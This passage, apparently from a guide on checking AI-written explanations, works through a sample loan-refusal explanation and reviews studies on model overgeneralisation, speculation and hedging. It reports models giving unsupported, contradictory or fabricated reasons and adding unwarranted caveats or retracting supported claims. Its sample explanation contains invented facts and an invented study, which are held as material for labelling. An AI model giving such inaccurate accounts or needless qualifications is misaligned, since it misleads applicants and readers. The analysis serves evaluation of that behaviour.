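Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical positive result. Among the human participants, 6% chose the generic and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as most people did.

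The alternatives have drawbacks too. Some participants thought "might" was too vague to be informative, and that "was effective" could imply that a treatment no longer works. But a writer can often state the limits of the evidence and still be clear. For example, "In this lender's 2015–2019 data, 30% of long-term borrowers defaulted" is easy to understand and gives more information than "long-term borrowers default".

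Evidence from outside the study can also support broader wording. Peters and colleagues note in *Generics in science communication* that DeepSeek often justified its broad readings by citing established knowledge or related findings. If several good studies support the wider claim, the checker should record them as evidence and not label the claim an unsupported generalisation. A checker can use the three markers to find claims to check, but the label depends on the evidence for each claim.

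### Evidence on newer models

Evidence from newer models is limited and mostly comes from different tasks. Grawitch gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts and their own article, and the models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. He calls this test anecdotal because it covered only one article.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trials. Of the six qualities it scored, the models did worst at avoiding claims with no basis in the trial record. But that score doesn't separate overgeneralised findings from other unsupported claims.

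The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues required models to quote the guidelines behind their answers. It counted *scope inflation*, such as extending advice for patients with diabetes to all patients, separately from *strength inflation*, such as turning "should" into "must". Depending on the model, scope inflation affected 0.7% to 3.6% of claims with a genuine quotation, and strength inflation affected 1.7% to 7.7%.

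These rates look far lower than Peters and Chin-Yee's partly because they count single claims instead of whole texts. Claude-opus-5 made 49 inflated claims of these two kinds in 222 answers, or about one for every four or five answers. Gpt-5.4 made about one for every ten answers. The task was also easier in one respect, because guidelines already state general recommendations and the models had to find a quotation for each claim. The newer models may well be better at keeping to the scope of their evidence, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

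### Applying a pattern to one person

A well-supported generalisation can still be a poor reason for a claim about one person. In the earlier invented lending example, 30% of long-term borrowers and 20% of others default. A lender with thousands of loans would have good reason to take this difference into account, but could infer little from it about a single borrower.

Seven out of ten long-term borrowers repay, so predicting default from a long term alone would be wrong 70% of the time. If half of the lender's customers choose long terms, the overall default rate is 25%, and learning that someone has a long loan raises their estimated chance of default only from 25% to 30%.

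Comparing two random borrowers, one with a long loan and one with a shorter loan, gives a similar picture:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both repay | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Only the long-term borrower defaults | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |
| Only the other borrower defaults | 0.7 × 0.2 | 14% |
| Both default | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |

In 62% of such pairs, the two borrowers have the same outcome.

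#### What more evidence can change

The applicant's record also shows no late payments in the past 36 months. Suppose that, among long-term borrowers, 80% of those who repay had a clean record like this when they applied, compared with 40% of those who default. Out of 1,000 long-term borrowers, the numbers would be:

| Record when applying | Repay | Default | Share who default |
|---|---|---|---|
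| No late payments | 560 | 120 | 18% |
| Late payments | 140 | 180 | 56% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 30% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

new odds of default = old odds × (share of defaulters with the evidence / share of repayers with the evidence)

The old odds are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. A clean record multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, which gives 3 to 14, or a probability of about 18%. That is below the 20% average for borrowers with shorter loans. On these figures, the payment record that sentence D leaves out matters more than the loan length it relies on. Details of income or other debts could raise or lower the estimate further.

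The applicant belongs to several groups, such as people with long loans, people with clean records and people who borrow €9,000, and each group may have a different default rate. Statisticians and philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the *reference class problem*. It has no general solution, but the narrowest group with enough reliable data is usually a better guide than a broad one. A checker should be suspicious of an explanation that uses a broad group when the file contains more specific evidence.

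#### When a base rate is enough

A *base rate* is how common something is in a group, such as the 30% default rate among long-term borrowers. It can support a cautious claim about one person. With the lender's study in the file, these claims would have different levels of support:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| "In our 2015–2019 data, borrowers with long loans defaulted more often than others" | Yes |
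| "Judging only by its length, your loan carries a somewhat higher risk than average" | Yes, if the older data still apply |
| "You will probably default" | No, because most long-term borrowers repay |
| "You manage money badly" | No, because the study measured defaults, and people can default after losing a job or falling ill |

The second claim is acceptable because it gives its basis and does not go beyond the figures. It would still be misleading if the explanation left out the clean payment record. If the default rate for long loans were 95% and the file contained nothing else relevant, "you will probably default" would also be reasonable.

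Even an accurate base rate doesn't explain the refusal unless it played a part in the decision. The attribution table shows that the 48-month term counted against the applicant, and the lender's study might explain why a scoring system would treat long loans this way. But the explanation still needs evidence that the system learned from the study's data or used them in some other way.

The actual loan file contains no such study, so D1 ("people who choose long terms manage money badly") is an unsupported generalisation. D3 gives D1 as the reason the applicant is a poor risk. It is also an unsupported generalisation, because only the length of the loan ties the applicant to the pattern. D2 ("you are a poor risk") still depends on the worksheet's assumption that the system refuses only poor risks.

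### Generic reasons in place of case facts

An explanation can look thorough while making limited use of the case. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the facts of each case and the relevant national law, then wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own.

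Even without guidance on how to reason, the model included 96% of the expected steps, such as asking whether the restriction on speech was lawful and proportionate. Raina and colleagues still describe its analyses as "structurally complete but substantively shallow". That may be slightly harsh, as the students rated how fully the model handled each step at 3.95 out of 5 on average, and at 4.45 when an expert had set out the steps in the prompt.

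The model's use of facts was weaker. Raina and colleagues compared the paragraphs of case facts that the model cited with those the Court cited. The overlap, measured as an F1 score from 0 to 1, was only 0.51 to 0.53, and detailed instructions barely changed it. Much of the factual basis for the Court's reasoning was therefore missing or different. This doesn't prove that the model filled the gaps with generic reasons, because it may have cited other relevant facts.

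The model predicted 77% to 82% of cases correctly, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have been correct in 77%. Since this method achieves the same or nearly the same accuracy while ignoring the facts, a correct prediction is poor evidence that the reasons given for it fit the case.

Legal rules are a good model for checking such reasons because they have explicit conditions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court work, includes an error called *statutory misapplication*, one form of which is using a legal provision when the facts don't meet its conditions. A checker can look for a fact that meets each condition. General claims about borrowers or patients rarely come with conditions, so the checker has to work out what they would be. For sentence D, the checker would ask which long-term borrowers manage money badly, and whether anything in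 the file besides the loan's length shows that this applicant is one of them.

The format that Li and colleagues use for health records includes part of this check because it requires a quotation from the patient's record for each reason, and a purely generic reason has none. Each reason also has a score for how much the quoted passage raised or lowered the prediction. A real quotation can still be followed by an unsupported general claim, as with the boy born at 32 weeks.

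Explanations can also make the opposite mistake and replace a fact in the file with a general expectation. For example, some employees' short work experience counted in their favour, but their explanations presented it as a weakness.

A quick way to find generic reasons is to imagine a different person who fits the same pattern. Sentence D would read the same for an applicant with a 48-month loan and ten recent late payments. The sentence "The 48-month term counted most against you, although your payment history counted in your favour" depends on what the table shows for the actual applicant, so it would be wrong for someone whose late payments had counted against them.

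## Finding speculation about causes, motives and outcomes

Sentence E of the loan explanation ("You may be planning to borrow elsewhere") is a guess about one person's intentions. Nothing in the file contradicts it, it contains nothing a checker could look up, and it doesn't apply a general pattern. A checker can show that it is speculation by finding another explanation that fits the evidence equally well.

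### The rival-account test

The test has three steps:

1. List what the evidence records, without interpreting it.
2. Name at least one rival account, meaning a different cause, motive, mechanism or outcome that fits the same observations.
3. Look for anything in the evidence that favours the claim over its rival.

For sentence E, the observations are the request for €9,000 over 48 months, the clean payment record, the blank savings field, the refusal and the attribution table. A rival explanation is that the applicant plans to borrow only from this lender. Every item in the file fits that explanation as well as it fits sentence E, so sentence E is speculation without evidence.

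An observation favours a claim over its rival if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the rival is. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of these two probabilities, which is what lowered the estimated risk for borrowers with clean records. For sentence E, there is no reason in the file to think the ratio differs from 1 for any item, so the odds don't change. A checker will rarely have the figures to calculate the ratio, but can often tell whether an observation favours one claim over the other.

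If some evidence favours the claim but a serious rival explanation remains, the claim is still speculation, though it may be worth offering to the reader as a conjecture. If the evidence rules out the serious rivals, the claim is supported. Far-fetched rivals, such as the possibility that someone forged the whole application, do not count, because they are always available and counting them would make every explanation speculation.

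The same test works for other guesses a model might make from the loan file:

| Claim | Kind of guess | Rival that also fits the file | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your record is clean because your income is steady" | Cause | You had no debts to repay | Income and debt records |
| "You chose 48 months because you can't afford higher payments" | Motive | You wanted to keep cash for emergencies | A budget, or your own account |
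| "The system marks down long loans because incomes change over time" | Mechanism | The lender's past long loans happened to go badly | The data behind the scoring system |
| "You would have fallen behind within a year" | Outcome | You would have paid on time | Results of similar loans, which would give only a probability |

### Inference to the best explanation

People often accept explanations they can't prove, and this is often reasonable. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard accounts of this kind of reasoning. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the word *abduction* for the step from an observed effect to a possible cause. Someone who finds their lawn wet may suppose that it rained, although a sprinkler would have had the same effect. Gilbert Harman later popularised *inference to the best explanation*,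 in which the reasoner compares several possible explanations. They tentatively accept the one that best accounts for all the evidence, considering how simple it is and how well it fits what they already know.

Suppose a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window. A burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and left through the window. A broken lock would make a burglary more likely, but a message from the friend apologising for taking the laptop would overturn that conclusion. The best explanation considered can also be wrong because nobody thought of the right one.

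Floridi and colleagues distinguish weak abduction, which produces a plausible story, from strong abduction, which chooses the best of several. Explanations written by language models often read like strong abduction when they contain only weak abduction. Sentence E is hardly even weak abduction, because the file contains no observation that a plan to borrow elsewhere is needed to explain.

They also argue that language models generate hypotheses but don't test them against reality unless other systems help. Such help is now common, since many models can search, run code and check results. But a model that writes a loan explanation from a fixed file can't find out what the applicant plans to do, however well it reasons.

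### What makes a conjecture acceptable

A conjecture is acceptable in an explanation if it meets four conditions:

- The explanation labels it as a conjecture.
- Some evidence favours it.
- The explanation names the serious rivals.
- The reader learns what would test it.

Suppose the file had also shown that another bank checked the applicant's credit record the day before the application. The model could then have written: "You may be planning to borrow elsewhere, because another bank checked your credit record the day before you applied. You might also have been opening an account there. A second loan application would confirm that you were planning to borrow." This meets all four conditions, but it wouldn't explain the refusal unless the attribution table showed that the credit check had counted against the applicant. No rewording of sentence E can meet the second condition with the actual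 file.

Current models can name rival explanations but often don't when asked for practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business findings in which two things occurred together without good evidence that one caused the other. In one, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. A response passed if it named a specific rival explanation or a specific flaw in the evidence.

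| Model | Asked to examine causal relationships | Asked for management advice | Advice after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the passes in the advice column came from the one scenario where the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or a convincing way to present one, and only one of 200 responses passed.

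The contrast comes partly from the experiment's design, because the prompts for the first and last columns included an instruction to think about causal relationships. The experiment therefore shows that models give rival accounts when asked for them and usually leave them out when the user seems to want a case for action. A request to explain a loan refusal is closer to the second situation, so a lender that wants rival accounts in its explanations should ask for them.

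### Epistemic overreach in explanations of sensor data

The most detailed study of this kind of speculation is *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), which had language models use phone and wearable data to explain why a student had an unusual day. The paper uses the term *epistemic overreach* for an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify. Such an explanation may still be true. A student who barely moved one Saturday may have been stressed, but step counts alone can't show it.

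They used three existing datasets on American college students, called StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. For each student they looked for days on which activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. This gave 829 cases. Each model received data for the unusual day and the two days before it, at one of three levels of evidence:

- The basic level covered activity, sleep and, where available, mood.
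- The middle level added signs of interaction, such as calls, conversations and phone use.
- The fullest level added context, such as class deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university calendar in the other two datasets.

Three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained every case at every level under two prompts, producing 14,922 explanations. The *open* prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The *evidence-bounded* prompt asked the same question but required the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause it couldn't trace to the data, treat missing values as missing, separate observations from interpretations, hedge when evidence was weak, and keep events in order. The open prompt also contained mild reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty, so an ordinary user's request might produce more overreach than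 the open prompt did.

#### The 16-item score

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The questions fall into five groups, and the last column below gives each group's average share of "yes" answers under the open prompt, as a range across the three datasets.

| Group | Questions | Example of a "yes" | Share marked "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | The explanation names a cause that the evidence doesn't support | 30–39% |
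| Confidence | 3 | It presents a speculative explanation as clear or established | 23–26% |
| Diagnosis | 3 | It infers distress or illness without enough support | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | It treats missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 2–4% |
| Timing | 4 | It blames a later event for an earlier one | Almost 0% |

The overreach score is the share of all 16 questions with the answer "yes":

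score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

Each *x* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In one GLOBEM case, a student had been much less active than usual, and the mood data were missing. GPT-5-nano was given the fullest evidence and the evidence-bounded prompt, but still suggested what might have caused the inactive day. The judge marked four items: an unsupported cause, overstated certainty, an overly broad conclusion about the student, and an inferred health condition or similar problem. This gave a score of 4/16, or 0.25.

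This score counts the forms of overreach in an explanation rather than the number of unsupported claims. An explanation that guesses at five causes gets the same mark for "unsupported cause" as one that guesses at one, while a single bad sentence can trigger several items. Scores also look low because the four timing questions almost never apply, so an explanation that failed all the others would score only 0.75. The score also includes problems other than speculation, since an overly broad conclusion is an unsupported generalisation and a timing error may contradict the input. The questions about causes and diagnosis come closest to measuring speculation.

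#### What the audit found

The table gives the average scores under the open prompt, followed by those under the evidence-bounded prompt:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
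| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

Under the open prompt, the average explanation had between two and three forms of overreach. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in order, but then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that the data didn't establish. A checker who verified only the numbers and dates would have missed most of the overreach.

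The evidence-bounded prompt cut the average score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. It cut GPT-5-nano's scores by about 60%, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. Prompts like this take little effort to add and are worth using, but a lender or an app maker would have to test one on its own model before relying on it.

Under the open prompt, giving the models more evidence lowered the average score from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but the score stayed at about 0.17 at all three evidence levels in StudentLife. Most of the fall came from Llama, whose score dropped to 0.016 in both datasets at the fullest level. GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher at the fullest level than at the basic level in all three datasets. Llama's drop could mean that it used the extra data to stay closer to the facts, or that it handled longer prompts poorly and explained less.

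Zhu and colleagues suggest that StudentLife had the highest average under the open prompt because details such as deadlines gave the models material for plausible stories. This can't be the whole reason, because the StudentLife score was just as high when the models saw only activity, sleep and mood. But they are right that such details can make speculation sound plausible. If a student has a deadline the day after a bad night, "you were worried about your assignment" sounds convincing, but the student may have slept badly because of a noisy neighbour.

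All three models were small, so the averages are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models overreach. A judge model assigned the labels, although two of the researchers checked the scoring questions on 100 explanations. Because nobody knew why the students had unusual days, the audit couldn't measure how often the guesses were right.

### A hedge is not evidence

The evidence-bounded prompt included an instruction to use phrases such as "may suggest" when the evidence was weak. Such phrases can make a guess sound more careful without supporting it. In one StudentLife case, a student had hardly moved and had slept for almost 14 hours. Llama wrote that it couldn't determine the reason conclusively, but still offered possible reasons. The judge marked five items, including an unsupported cause, for a score of 0.31.

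The claim "your low activity may reflect stress" overreaches, even with "may", if the record contains only step counts and hours of sleep, because those data give no evidence about stress. If the student had reported feeling very stressed that evening, some evidence would support the claim.

Readers usually assume that an explanation mentions a possibility for a reason, so the hedged sentence implies that something in this record points to stress. The checker should test that implied claim, because the literal one is almost impossible to fault when nearly anyone's low activity may reflect stress.

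#### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

Hedges could still help readers if models used them mainly for claims that turn out to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open-weight models do this, using 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

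Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. If someone picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more tentative one was wrong, they would be right 56% of the time (tossing a coin for ties), compared with 50% by chance. Models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often when they had to guess at a missing detail (27.3% for the incomplete questions and 22.3% for the full ones).

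*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which deals with conflicts between sources of knowledge, has more encouraging results. The accuracy of two models' answers fell steadily as the wording became less certain:

| Wording of the answer | Qwen: correct | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
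| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

However, Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers, and Llama used none in 29%. The two studies are compatible because a hedge can be a useful warning when it appears, even though its absence is poor evidence that a claim is right.

Hedges are also imprecise. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI model seemed in answers with different hedges. People gave the lowest and highest probability that fitted each answer, and these were 22 to 29 percentage points apart on average, depending on the language. In tests of 23 small and medium-sized model variants, the hedges matched accuracy less well than the models' internal probabilities did on multiple-choice questions.

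Software can adjust the hedges after a model has written its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one such method, but its results can only be as good as the measure of confidence it starts from.

Even perfect hedging of this kind wouldn't solve the problem with sentence E. These studies used questions with known answers, where a well-chosen hedge shows how likely the model is to be right. A model might have read many stories in which people with long loans are short of money, and so be fairly sure that they are. Its hedge could match that confidence even if the applicant's file contained nothing on the subject.

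### Too much caution

A model can avoid speculation by explaining almost nothing. One of the sensor explanations with a perfect overreach score of zero described a student's low activity and long sleep, compared them with the days before, and gave no cause. It was accurate, but a student who wanted to know what might have contributed to the day would have learned little beyond what a chart could show. The score doesn't penalize this. Some explanations in the Chinese fact-checking study had the same fault.

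Models can also obscure a supported claim with caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to each revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. They then counted the added qualifications that had no basis in the text the model had received.

In paragraphs that analysed results, the original authors used 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o also used 0.04, Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.08, GPT-5.5 used 0.47 and GPT-6-astra used 1.30. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims. In one case it wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores supported the authors' conclusion.

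The number of unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the text, none of them produced more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. Asking for scientific accuracy produced many more, and asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most. A lender who told a model to write explanations that would survive an appeal might see a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

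Two doctoral students compared a sample of the changes with the full papers and found some of the caution justified. They agreed that 18 changes were retractions, of which both considered 13 warranted and one unnecessary. They also checked 60 added qualifications, and both found 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. A checker should therefore take the objection seriously when a model withdraws a claim, but a new caveat often adds nothing.

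Automated scoring may encourage these caveats. When Liao and colleagues had a program remove the unsupported qualifications from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, but four human readers found the heavily qualified versions harder to read. Some of the drop in the AI scores may be due to content lost in the trimming, but anyone who uses a judge model to choose between explanations should check that it isn't giving higher scores just for caveats.

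*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) distinguishes clarifications that help readers understand how far a conclusion goes from exclusions added when that is already clear. Telling a model to avoid defensive writing reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

A caveat is also a claim, so a checker can ask what in the evidence supports it:

| Sentence in a loan explanation | Assessment |
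|---|---|
| "The file doesn't record your savings" | Useful, because the field is blank |
| "The 48-month term may have been one of several factors" | Too weak, because the table shows that it counted most |
| "The attribution table may contain errors" | Unsupported, unless something in the file suggests an error |

### The case for letting models guess

If models left out everything they weren't sure of, readers would lose a lot of correct information. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulate a model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong and has a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct answers.

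They would rather the model give the answer with an honest hedge, so that a mistake becomes "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because she separates the diagnoses she is sure of from the possibilities she is still testing. Hedging every answer equally would not give readers this distinction. If a model is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, its confidence is accurate on average, but readers can't tell which answers to doubt.

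Their argument concerns factual questions, where the hedge should match the model's own uncertainty. When a model explains a particular case, the hedge also has to match the evidence in the file. With that condition, the argument is strong when the reader can test the guesses. For example, an engineer with a failed pump may want a list of possible causes, including unlikely ones, because each suggests something to inspect.

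A loan applicant already knows whether they plan to borrow elsewhere, and a student may well know why they stayed in bed, so asking them is often better than guessing. Asking "Were you ill that day, or was something worrying you?" avoids making a claim about the student, and the answer could provide evidence missing from the sensor data.

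## Labelling claims that fit more than one kind

Some claims meet the tests for more than one of the four kinds. "Such loans default twice as often", from sentence C, contains a figure that someone could look up, but it is also a general statement about loans. A checker who always asks the same questions in the same order will at least give similar claims the same label.

### Six questions in order

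For each claim on the worksheet, the checker works down this list and stops at the first question that produces a label:

1. *Is it a claim at all?* Apologies, requests and most questions aren't, so they need no label.
2. *Does the input support it, and by what step?* If so, it is supported, and the checker writes down the step.
3. *Does the input contradict it?* If so, it is a contradiction of the input.
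4. *Does it name a particular that someone could look up?* If so, the search decides whether it is true but absent from the input, a mistaken fact or a fabricated fact.
5. *Does it rest on a general pattern?* If the pattern is wider than its evidence, or nothing shows that the case fits it, the claim is an unsupported generalisation.
6. *Is what remains a cause, motive, mechanism or outcome?* If so, it is speculation.

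Some questions contain hidden claims. "Why did you miss those payments?" assumes that the applicant missed some, so the checker adds that assumption to the worksheet. A claim still unclassified after all six questions is usually a value judgement, such as "long loans are unwise", and the checker can record it as an opinion.

The question about support comes early because answering it settles most claims in a decent explanation and keeps the checker from flagging supported claims by mistake. For example, the figure in "You would repay an average of €187.50 a month before interest" is €9,000 divided by 48, but it looks invented to a checker who hasn't done the division.

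A checker looks for contradictions between the claim and the source document before searching elsewhere. In the Olympics example, a checker who searched first would confirm that the Games took place in Paris and miss that the document placed them on Mars.

The checker should consider particulars before patterns because a search can often confirm or refute a particular. If the order were reversed, the checker would label "such loans default twice as often" a generalisation and might never look for the figure.

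Speculation comes last in the list because almost any unsupported claim, including an invented study, could be called a guess. Putting it last limits the label to claims that the evidence leaves open.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also has a judge model work through a series of yes-or-no questions to compare an answer with a reference answer. The instructions distinguish claims that are missing from the reference from claims that contradict it, but the only final labels are "hallucination" and "not hallucination", so a reader can't tell from the label what kind of evidence to look for next.

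When a whole sentence needs a single label, for example in a count, the checker can use the label from the earliest question that any of the sentence's claims failed. Sentence B contains a fabricated fact and a contradiction, and it counts as a contradiction because the question about contradictions comes first.

### When to add a second label

The first label describes what is wrong with a claim, and a second label is useful when the error has a separate source. Suppose an explanation reads "Your short work history counted against you, because employers value experience", but the attribution table shows that work history counted in the person's favour. The claim about work history is a contradiction, and the general belief about employers produced it. An editor who corrected only the direction would leave in a reason that no longer fits the sentence.

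Some annotation schemes, such as the one in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) for descriptions of images, allow only one label for each marked stretch of text. This keeps totals simple but loses the origin of the error. A checker can keep both by assigning more than one label and counting only the first.

The origin is often hard to establish. For example, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that scores loan applications and had a small language model explain the scores. They audited one explanation in detail, for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The system estimated a 94% probability of default. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income and venture purpose as reasons for the high risk, but according to the attributions, all three had lowered it.

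Pratama and Tseng attribute these claims to the model's prior beliefs that high income is good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. This explains the venture claim well but not the income claim, because a belief that high income is good would have led the model to the right answer. The model may instead have turned a favourable fact into a reason for a bad score, as several models did in the fairness study of attribution tables.

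All three claims are therefore contradictions, but only the venture claim has a good case for "unsupported generalisation" as a second label. That label is tentative because the explanation never states the belief. A checker should add a second label with confidence only when the origin is visible in the text, as it is in the sentence about employers. The audit covers one applicant and a model with 2.7 billion parameters, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

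The same explanation never mentioned the size of the loan, which had raised the risk almost three times as much as any other factor. The six questions can't reveal this fault because an omission is not a claim, so Pratama and Tseng separately check that the explanation names the most important factor.

### The loan explanation, labelled

The table applies the procedure to sentences A to F. Sentence F ("Your low savings were a concern") makes two claims, so it has two rows. Confidence is high if further evidence is unlikely to change the label, medium if one more check could change it, and low if the label depends on how someone reads the claim.

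| Claim | Evidence consulted | Label | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The 48-month term counted most against you | Attribution table | Supported | The table shows it directly | High |
| B1: You made late payments | Payment record | Fabricated fact | The file contains no late payment | Medium; older records might |
| B2: They counted against you | Attribution table | Contradiction of the input | Payment history counted in the applicant's favour | High |
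| C1: A 2024 central bank study reported a finding on such loans | File, central bank publications | Fabricated fact | No such study exists | High |
| C2: Such loans default twice as often | File, official loan figures | Fabricated fact | No figures show a doubled rate | Medium; other lending data might |
| D1: People who choose long terms manage money badly | File | Unsupported generalisation | The file has no evidence about such borrowers | High |
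| D2: You are a poor risk | Decision, payment record | Speculation; second label, unsupported generalisation | The refusal is some evidence, but the lender may refuse people for other reasons | Low |
| D3: D1 is the reason for D2 | File | Unsupported generalisation | Only the length of the loan ties the applicant to the pattern | High |
| E: You may be planning to borrow elsewhere | File | Speculation | A plan to borrow only from this lender fits equally well | High |
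| F1: Your savings are low | Savings field | Fabricated fact | The field is blank | Medium; the applicant could settle it |
| F2: Your savings counted against you | Attribution table | Fabricated fact | The table has no entry for savings | Medium; a fuller table might |

D2 has the least certain label. If "you are a poor risk" means the applicant probably won't repay, it is a prediction that the file doesn't establish. If it means "our system rated you a poor risk", a lender's note saying that it refuses only applicants above a certain risk score would support it. The second label is safe because the word "so" in sentence D shows where the claim came from.

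### Sentence F

A blank savings field doesn't contradict "your savings are low", because the applicant might have €200 in the bank and have skipped the question.

The explanation describes the applicant's savings as "low", but the file contains no information about them. The claim is vague because it gives no figure, but it is about one person's money at one time, and a bank statement would settle it. It therefore gets the label "fabricated fact" at the fourth question. This label is also more useful than "speculation", because the lender then knows to find out what the applicant's savings are or delete the sentence. "Speculation" would suggest that adding "may" could help.

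The label is provisional until someone asks the applicant. The claim would be true but absent from the input if a statement showed €200, and a mistaken fact if it showed €20,000. In either case, the model had no basis for the claim when it wrote it.

The claim would be a generalisation if the explanation had derived it from a pattern, as in "People who ask for 48 months usually have little saved, so your low savings were a concern." The checker would then need the same kinds of evidence as for sentence D. A model may well have used that pattern to write sentence F without stating it. But the text doesn't show this, so a checker who added the second label would be speculating about the model.

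Whether F1 is supported also depends on what the blank means. F1 would be supported if the instructions on the application form were to leave the field empty when the applicant had no savings. In the German loan data used in the fairness study, a single category covers both people with no savings and people whose savings are unknown, so an explanation could easily describe unknown savings as no savings.

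Scoring systems can fill gaps too. In Pratama and Tseng's data, 9.56% of applications had no interest rate and 2.75% had no length of employment. Before scoring the applications, their software estimated the missing values from similar ones. If the lender's system had done this with savings, a low estimate could have counted against the applicant. The accurate sentence would then be "We had no figure for your savings, and our system used a low estimate", and a record of the estimate would support it.

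Doctors see similar errors in notes written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. In the trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations, including weights, blood pressures and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. *Beyond human ears* describes notes recording examinations that never took place. Like F1, these entries fill a gap with a detail about the case.

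In the same trial, 16% of respondents noticed bias, and the software sometimes favoured particular diagnoses and their typical features. A symptom listed in a note only because most patients with the diagnosis have it would be an unsupported generalisation. These percentages are shares of staff who noticed a problem, not of faulty notes.

### Three more hard cases

#### An invented study cited for a true claim

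The sentence "A 2023 study by the Lisbon Heart Institute found that smoking raises the risk of heart disease" makes a true claim about smoking, and plenty of real research supports it. But if neither the study nor the institute exists, the study is a fabricated fact.

When a sentence correctly says that smoking harms the heart but cites an invented study, both labels should stand. If the checker marked the whole sentence "fabricated", a reader might conclude that smoking is harmless to the heart. If the checker passed it because the medical claim is correct, the invented study would remain for others to cite. The remedy is to replace the reference with a real one.

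*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* puts false or outdated claims and incorrect or fabricated references in separate categories of medical error. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) give a practical reason for separating them. In orthodontics, an invented reference and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things, although an overall hallucination rate counts them equally.

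#### Speculation stated as fact

Without its hedge, sentence E would read "You are planning to borrow elsewhere." Under the guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, this difference decides the label. An unsupported claim presented as fact is a hallucination, while a wrong answer given with hesitation is only an error.

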